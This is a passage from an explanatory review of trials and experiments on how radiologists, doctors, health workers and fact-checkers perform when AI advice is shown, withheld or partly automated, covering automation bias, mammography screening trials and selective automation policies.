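The suggestions were simulated, and the ten correct ones at the start gave radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A real system's mistakes might be less frequent, or might occur mostly on images that are also hard for people. The experiment shows how badly wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

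*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare the same people with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. That is too few readings to establish that AI errors don't sway experts, and they did sway the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

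Wrong advice can also change how doctors plan a patient's care without changing how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast imaging simulation with residents (doctors training in a specialty). When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the correct BI-RADS category still changed the patient's care plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A hospital that checked only their BI-RADS ratings would have missed these changes.

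The chest X-ray radiologists may have relied on the AI less than the mammogram radiologists did because they saw probabilities and had to decide for themselves how to use them. The mammogram radiologists saw a ready-made answer, after the AI had given ten correct ones in a row. No study has tested this explanation by changing only the format of the output.

Limiting AI to senior staff might prevent some of the worst cases of automation bias, but it wouldn't ensure that those staff used AI well. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Of all the radiologists studied, 48% did better with it.

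### Screening trials with a fixed protocol

In these experiments, each radiologist decided how to use the AI's output. Screening programmes can instead set a protocol for when readers see the AI's output and how many people read each image. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer.

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

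*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

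| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (called back, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
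| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives (women called back minus cancers detected). A ban on AI would have meant double reading for everyone, which was already a demanding alternative because two radiologists checked every image.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did, but they did not show that AI reduces it.

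Finding more cancers isn't always better for patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest might have turned up at the next screening round, and finding them sooner could help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

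The Swedish programme did better when radiologists read mammograms with the AI's help, which may seem to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that a highlighted area tells a radiologist where to look, so it can reveal a tumour that they overlooked, while a probability only gives them another opinion to weigh. The Swedish AI was also a more recent commercial product. The trial tested the whole protocol at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the highlighting and how much from sending high-risk mammograms to two readers.

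*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study in which 10,889 women had standard double reading while an AI analysed the same images. The AI's opinion was hidden until the radiologists had finished. When the AI recommended calling a woman back and the radiologists had not, reviewers looked at her mammogram again with the AI's findings.

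This happened for 1,345 women. The reviewers called back 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Under a ban, radiologists would have missed those 11 cancers, at least until later. If the reviewers had followed the AI every time, they would have called back all 1,345 women, about one in eight of those screened. They dismissed most of these recommendations quickly, often because earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed. They needed 30 seconds or less for 63% of the images.

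The extra review alone increased the number of readings by 6%. To save work, de Vries and colleagues simulated a protocol in which the AI also replaced the second reader when its result matched the first reader's decision not to call a woman back. This protocol still detected the 11 extra cancers and cut readings by up to 31%. But a simulation can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew an AI was the second reader, and the study doesn't yet have figures for interval cancers.

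A Spanish trial tested a protocol that went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Radiologists also double-read every mammogram in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI protocol left radiologists about a third of the mammograms to read. The protocol found 15% more cancers than standard double reading, but it called back nearly 15% more women.

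Extra callbacks can use up the time that AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would exceed the saving from replacing one of the two readers with AI. In the MASAI trial, the share rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

If radiologists don't read the cases that AI rates as low-risk, they also can't catch the cancers it misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists would use the time saved. For example, they might be able to diagnose other patients sooner where a staff shortage is causing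 delays.

MASAI's results may not hold everywhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection. It puts the average AUC of AI reading mammograms alone at about 0.89, but gives a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting. A programme that buys an AI because of the Swedish results still needs to test it on its own patients.

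England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang Jiawei of Xinhua (2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image. The trial can therefore show whether AI could safely replace the second reader on some mammograms, but not whether any mammogram could safely go without a human reader.

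## Doctors given sound or faulty chatbot advice

A screening programme can decide in advance when its radiologists see the AI's output, but doctors with access to a chatbot usually decide for themselves whether to consult it, what to tell it and what to do with its answer. In an early trial where doctors made these choices, access to a chatbot made almost no difference.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Half could also use GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them.

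For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked every part. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

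A hospital that withheld GPT-4 from these doctors would have lost little, although, as Sánchez notes, the interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit. There are two possible explanations for why the doctors gained so little, but the trial tested neither. The doctors may have prompted GPT-4 less effectively than the researchers, who had refined their own prompt over several rounds and pasted in the whole case. Of the 50 doctors, 29 used chatbots less than once a month or had never tried one, and Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

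### Larger gains in later trials

Most later trials found some benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, with or without GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o also improved performance in a trial of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

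The gain was larger in a trial on kidney disease. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) included 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. One group diagnosed difficult written cases alone. The other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the participant's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

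Participants were right 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2% without them, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so this understates how easily a wrong suggestion could mislead someone.

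Two features of the trial made the AI look more helpful than it was. The group without AI had no other resources, whereas Goh's doctors could search the web. And before seeing any suggestion, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other group, perhaps because people try less hard when they know help is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32 points that the AI group gained by revising.

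How doctors and AI divide the work may also matter. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 customised to collaborate on a diagnosis, giving either the first opinion or a second one. Bentegeac and colleagues quote the scores as 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, 75% for doctors with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. As in the kidney trial, a ban would have lowered accuracy, but doctors using the AI still scored lower than the AI did alone.

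### Trained doctors in Pakistan

Two trials in Pakistan studied doctors who had learned about a chatbot's weaknesses before using it. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed the study between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, all of them had 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI errors. They then had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, using conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. As in Goh's trial, graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

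Doctors averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (5.5 to 17.5). But LUMS reports that doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, often because it had missed warning signs or the patient's circumstances. Always deferring to GPT-4o would have raised the average score but lowered scores in those cases.

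Both groups had been trained, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the difference from Goh's result came from the training. The difference may also reflect a lower starting point, since the doctors without AI scored about 31 points lower than their American counterparts and had much more room to improve.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed the same length of training. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted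 ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, they lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and diagnostic accuracy by about 37 points in each of the other three. Wrong advice could still mislead these doctors after twenty hours of training. It is unknown whether they would have been misled more often without the training, because everyone in this trial was trained too.

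The trial also had no group without AI, so on its own it can't tell a hospital whether to withhold the tool.

### When withholding advice would pay

Together, the two trials can give a rough idea of how often advice would have to be wrong before withholding it became the better policy. Withholding is better once doctors' average accuracy across right and wrong advice falls below their accuracy without advice.

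Let *G* be the number of points that doctors gain, compared with working alone, when the advice is right. Let *L* be the number they lose when it is wrong. The two policies then tie when the share of wrong advice is

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In the first Pakistani trial, *G* was 27.5 points. In the second, doctors given faulty advice scored about 28 points lower than those given sound advice, so *L* would be only half a point, and withholding advice would help only if at least about 98% of it were wrong. Using the less favourable ends of both confidence intervals, a gain of 22.8 and a drop of 39.4, lowers that threshold to 58%.

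Several assumptions lie behind these figures:

- Sound advice would have helped the second group as much as access to GPT-4o helped the first.
- The planted errors did harm only in the cases that contained them.
- Every point on the marking scheme matters equally to patients.
- Doctors would trust the tool just as much if it failed more often.

The first assumption is the weakest. With sound advice, the second group scored 84.9%, while the first group scored 71.4% with access to the same model. The second group may have been more able or had easier cases. Either way, it would have had less to gain from AI, so fewer errors would justify withholding it. If those doctors would have scored 74% alone, as Goh's did, withholding AI would be justified once about 39% of the advice was wrong. If they would have scored 80%, the threshold would be about 18%.

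*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct estimate because it reports the same doctors' answers before and after right and wrong advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

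The published counts imply that CORA was wrong on 92 of the 736 occasions, or 12.5%. Doctors' accuracy rose by about 16 points (from 73.4% to 89.6%) when CORA was right and fell by about 18 points (from 52.2% to 33.7%) when it was wrong. Withholding CORA's answers would therefore have improved accuracy overall only if more than about 47% of them had been wrong. Some of the rise may have come from having a second look at the question, in which case that threshold would be lower.

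A simulation of live consultations gives a similar result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. In 140 of them, a separate assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

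The researchers also ran the assistant hidden from the doctors in the other 120 consultations, which let them check how often doctors would have made its mistakes anyway. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 where the doctor couldn't. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance, although more than half might have happened anyway. The difference in rates could also be due to chance.

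In an estimate from the same data, first diagnoses were about 18 points more accurate with the assistant when it was right and about 18 points less accurate when it was wrong. The estimate assumes that every first diagnosis matching a right suggestion was itself right.

| Evidence | Gain when advice was right | Loss when advice was wrong | Share of wrong advice at which withholding pays | Share wrong in the study |
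|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pakistani trials combined | 27.5 points | 0.5 points | 98% | Set by the researchers |
| Same, if doctors would score 74% alone | 10.9 points | 17.1 points | 39% | Set by the researchers |
| Chanda and colleagues | 16.1 points | 18.5 points | 47% | 12.5% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 17.6 points | 18.0 points | About 49% | 38% |

The last row is based on very small numbers. Doctors got the first diagnosis right in only 14 of the 47 consultations with a hidden wrong suggestion and 6 of the 51 with a visible one. Still, the estimates suggest that withholding advice improves accuracy only if the advice is wrong in at least about two cases out of five, unless the doctors are already very good at the task.

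Abandoning a correct diagnosis may be worse than failing to correct a wrong one. In the dermatology study, doctors gained a net 104 correct answers when CORA was right and lost 17 when it was wrong. At CORA's actual error rate, withholding CORA would have been better only if each lost answer did more than six times as much harm as each gained answer did good.

The error rate also depends on the model and on how familiar the cases are. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA without doctors on open-ended questions drawn from case reports too recent to be in the underlying models' training data. They counted only the 44% of questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. CORA was wrong on about 38% of these questions with Llama 4, an open-weight model from the family used in the study with doctors, and on about 20% with GPT-5. A hospital might therefore benefit from withholding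 a weak model for unusual cases but lose a great deal by withholding a strong one.

### Wrong answers that look well supported

Doctors in the dermatology study judged whether each source supported CORA's answer rather than simply deferring to it. Their judgments helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who checked found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others.

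The same test failed badly when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. When doctors started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought they saw support. In the other 15 cases they had just checked the sources, so telling them to check would not have kept them from giving up the right answer.

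Explanations have also had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images and varied how GPT-4 presented its advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) compared with no advice. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but either of these gains could have been due to chance.

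GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so part of the advantage came from better advice. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helps doctors spot errors. Yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning (30%) as with the single diagnosis (25% to 31%). The ranked list misled them most. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because the list looked like the work of a careful colleague.

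### Novices and specialists

A single rule for the whole staff will suit only some doctors if some gain much more from AI than others. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital diagnose five rare blood diseases each, first alone and then with ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses and its reasoning. The output significantly improved the accuracy of the less experienced doctors, but not that of specialists. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes did worse.

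The Spanish simulation showed a similar pattern. The assistant raised accuracy by about 35 points for the quarter of doctors who had done worst without it. The best quarter did about 3 points worse with it, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 on the easiest.

Some of this pattern is an artefact. The researchers ranked the doctors and cases by their results in unassisted consultations, then used those same results as the baseline for comparison. A doctor who was unlucky in those consultations would be ranked in the bottom group and seem to improve with AI whatever advice it gave, and a lucky one would seem to get worse. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

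Other trials didn't find it. In the kidney trial, the benefit didn't differ significantly with experience or specialty, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference. In Goh's trial, the estimated gain was 3 points for doctors still in training and half a point for fully qualified doctors, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

A hospital that restricted chatbots to senior doctors would exclude less experienced doctors, who probably gain most from them. But less experienced doctors may also be the easiest to mislead, as the inexperienced radiologists were when shown wrong suggestions on mammograms. A better rule for them might depend on whether someone senior reviews the decision, which none of these trials tested.

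### What written cases leave out

Before a case is written up, someone has interviewed and examined the patient and decided which facts to record. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their result doesn't support letting a model diagnose alone. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat human clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

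Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested advice on real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have three years of training, saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health workers could revise it. A doctor then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (Because of a software error, the researchers could use these comparisons for only 491 patients.)

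The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the advice helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans, and laboratory tests also suggested little benefit. The advice led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It didn't help them find significantly more illness.

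The problem was partly missing facts, because the model could comment only on what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded instead, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

The study also tests general caution, because the researchers had trained the health workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Caution kept them from following most of the advice but didn't help them choose well. The recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Since the workers could barely filter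 advice of that quality, one would expect an average benefit near zero.

A larger trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tracked what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The AI, based on GPT-4o, checked their electronic notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it found a problem (WNYC, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

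Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Notes were clearly better with AI, so a ban would have made documentation worse. The trial doesn't show whether a ban would also have increased treatment failure, the outcome that matters most to patients.

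The Kenyan trial also gives a rare estimate of how often real advice is wrong. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert and rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The 14-point drop in the second Pakistani trial doesn't predict what would happen in a clinic, because the researchers planted errors in half the cases to study how doctors react to them. Real errors may also be easier or harder to notice than planted ones.

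Clinical officers fully followed the red-alert advice in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, and the experts thought their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. In at least 634 of those 716 cases, the experts had rated the advice safe and appropriate, so the main problem appears to have been under-reliance. A warning to distrust the AI would probably have made under-reliance worse.

But the clinical officers might have had better reasons than the experts could see. They had met the patients, and in the Nigerian study, reviewers who only read the notes were more impressed by AI-assisted plans than were doctors who had examined the patients. The experts could also have missed advice that was wrong because of something not in the notes, in which case 4.2% would be too low.

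Doctors also have less time in a clinic. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, with no patients waiting. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, including the time spent talking to the patient. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant made consultations 10.7% longer, and a busy clinic might not have the extra time. Hurried doctors might accept more advice unchecked, or ignore the tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes earlier research on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

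## A fact-checking experiment that withheld, showed or automated AI judgments

None of the trials with doctors let the AI decide any cases alone, so they can't show whether a hospital would do better to withhold the AI, show it or put it in charge of some decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared these options directly on a fact-checking task. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, where they could only calculate how well dividing cases between people and AI would work. This time the researchers used one group of people to work out the best policies and then tested those policies on another.

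### The task

Participants judged whether factual statements were true. The researchers took 41,969 statements from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables and other annotators checked. Participants knew that about 65% of the statements were true. They used a slider to give the probability that each statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They could search the web, and the screen included a link to a Google search on the subject. After each answer, they saw whether they had been right.

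Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could also win $20 in a lottery, and their chances rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they gave. This gave them a reason to check carefully and report honestly how sure they were.

The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. These raw scores did not match how often the statements were true, so the researchers sorted them into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. An estimate of 80% meant that 80% of the statements in that group were true. Participants learned this before they started.

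In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans checked 30 statements each, which produced 45,030 judgments. They saw the AI's estimate every time.

### Who should decide which statements

The researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the statement is true. Someone who follows the AI answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so their chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. An organisation would get the most correct answers by leaving a statement to a person when *V*(*x*) is higher than that chance, and to the AI when it is lower.

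| AI's estimate that the statement is true (*x*) | Person who sees the estimate, *V*(*x*) | Following the AI | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 65% | 67% | 65% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. In that range, the estimate was not much better than a guess, and people could look the statement up. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI.

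The gains and losses almost cancelled out. People who saw the AI's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, and always following the AI would have given the right answer 73.3% of the time. Comparing only those averages would suggest that it hardly mattered whether people or the AI made the decisions.

### Predicting policies that nobody had tried

*V*(*x*) can also predict how accurate people would be under other policies, provided that their accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. If a rule withholds the AI, participants know only that about 65% of statements are true, which is equivalent to seeing an AI that answers 65% every time. Their predicted accuracy is therefore *V*(65%), or 67.3%, only 1.9 percentage points above the 65.4% they would score by answering "true" to everything.

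The researchers made predictions for three other policies:

- *A three-level signal.* People see 24%, 57% or 81% instead of the AI's exact estimate, depending on whether that estimate is low, middling or high.
- *Selective automation with advice.* The AI decides statements with an estimate below 33% or above 69%. People decide the rest and see the AI's estimates for them.
- *Selective automation without advice.* The AI decides slightly more of the statements. People decide the rest and know only that 57% of them are true.

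The shape of *V*(*x*) suggests that people are at least as accurate with exact AI estimates as with vaguer ones, even though they may stop checking when the AI is nearly certain. Suppose that half of a batch of statements have an estimate of 40% and half have 80%. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of *V*(40%) and *V*(80%). If they see 60% for every statement, it is *V*(60%). Because the estimated curve bends upwards, the average is at least as high as *V*(60%).

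### The measured results

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five policies in random order. The researchers had registered the policies and their cut-offs the month before, in an amendment to their research plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), so they could not choose either to fit the results.

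| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Show the AI's estimate, person decides | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Show a three-level signal, person decides | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Automate confident cases, leave the rest to unaided people | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Automate confident cases, show people the estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Follow the AI every time | 73.3% | Not tested on people |

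The 73.5% in the second row is the first group's accuracy under the same policy. For selective automation, the researchers combined people's measured accuracy on their share of the statements with the AI's expected accuracy on the rest.

Withholding the AI was the least accurate policy, scoring about 3.5 points lower than showing people the AI's estimates, 4.4 points lower than following the AI every time and 6 points lower than the best policy. Some participants may have used their own AI when the researchers withheld theirs, but surveys from around that time found that fewer than 10% of the recruitment site's users did so frequently.

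People still contributed something, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than following the AI every time, too large a difference to be due to chance. But once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. *V*(*x*) is fairly flat in the middle, so an estimate of 45% helps a person about as much as one of 60%.

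An AI's output can therefore be hidden from people and still be used in the decision. Berger and colleagues evaluated another way to do this. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and when they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer. Using the unaided judgments in their ten datasets, they calculated that this procedure would be 4.45 points more accurate than giving people AI advice. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice adopted it. The procedure takes more staff time, since between 22% and 49% of cases need a second person.

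Selective automation saved time in the fact-checking experiment. People working without AI spent an average of 48 seconds per statement. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and unaided people decided the rest, the average across all statements was 16 seconds.

Three of the five predictions were off by at most 0.7 points. In the other two cases, people did 1.6 points better than predicted when they worked without the AI and 1.2 points worse when they worked with it, so its estimates helped them less than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, so people lose less when they can't see its estimate.

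More elaborate policies would have added little. A formula that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's estimate would have scored 75.3%, barely more than the best policy. Setting separate cut-offs for stronger and weaker fact-checkers would have raised predicted accuracy by at most half a point.

### Why people overruled a confident AI

Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They may have underrated the AI or overrated their own evidence. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used people's answers without AI to estimate how informative their own evidence was. They then compared the way people combined that evidence with the AI's estimate to the way they should have combined it.

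Participants' overconfidence explained most of the problem. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. In the first stage, statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called certainly true were false 16% of the time. They made these mistakes even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

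The researchers also fitted a formula like the one they had used for the radiologists, in which the right weight for each source of evidence is 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

In a hypothetical example, the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. A quick search finds evidence that is three times as common for false statements as for true ones. The correct odds are now 4 to 3, or 57%, so the best answer is still "true". A checker who applies the estimated weights arrives at 34% and answers "false". If she gave the AI its full weight but still overrated her search, she would arrive at 41% and still answer "false".

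The radiologists had the opposite problem. They gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's evidence far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. The two experiments also differed in the task and the AI, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. As with the radiologists, a warning to distrust the AI would probably make the fact-checkers less accurate.

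Participants also made less effort when the AI gave a confident estimate. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. Some of this is sensible, because checking is less likely to change an answer that is almost certainly right. The effect was fairly small when averaged over all statements, with people using outside sources for 63% of statements when they could see the AI's estimate and 69% when they couldn't. The quality of their own evidence hardly changed, except on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where it pointed to the right answer 2.7 points less often.

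The researchers calculate that an organisation could raise accuracy to 74.7% without any automation by exaggerating the AI's estimates to offset overconfidence, if people kept responding as they had to honest figures. Once people learned what the exaggerated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for honest estimates.

### Selective automation in other experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested selective automation at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. When the vote replaced the AI's answer on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked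 well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

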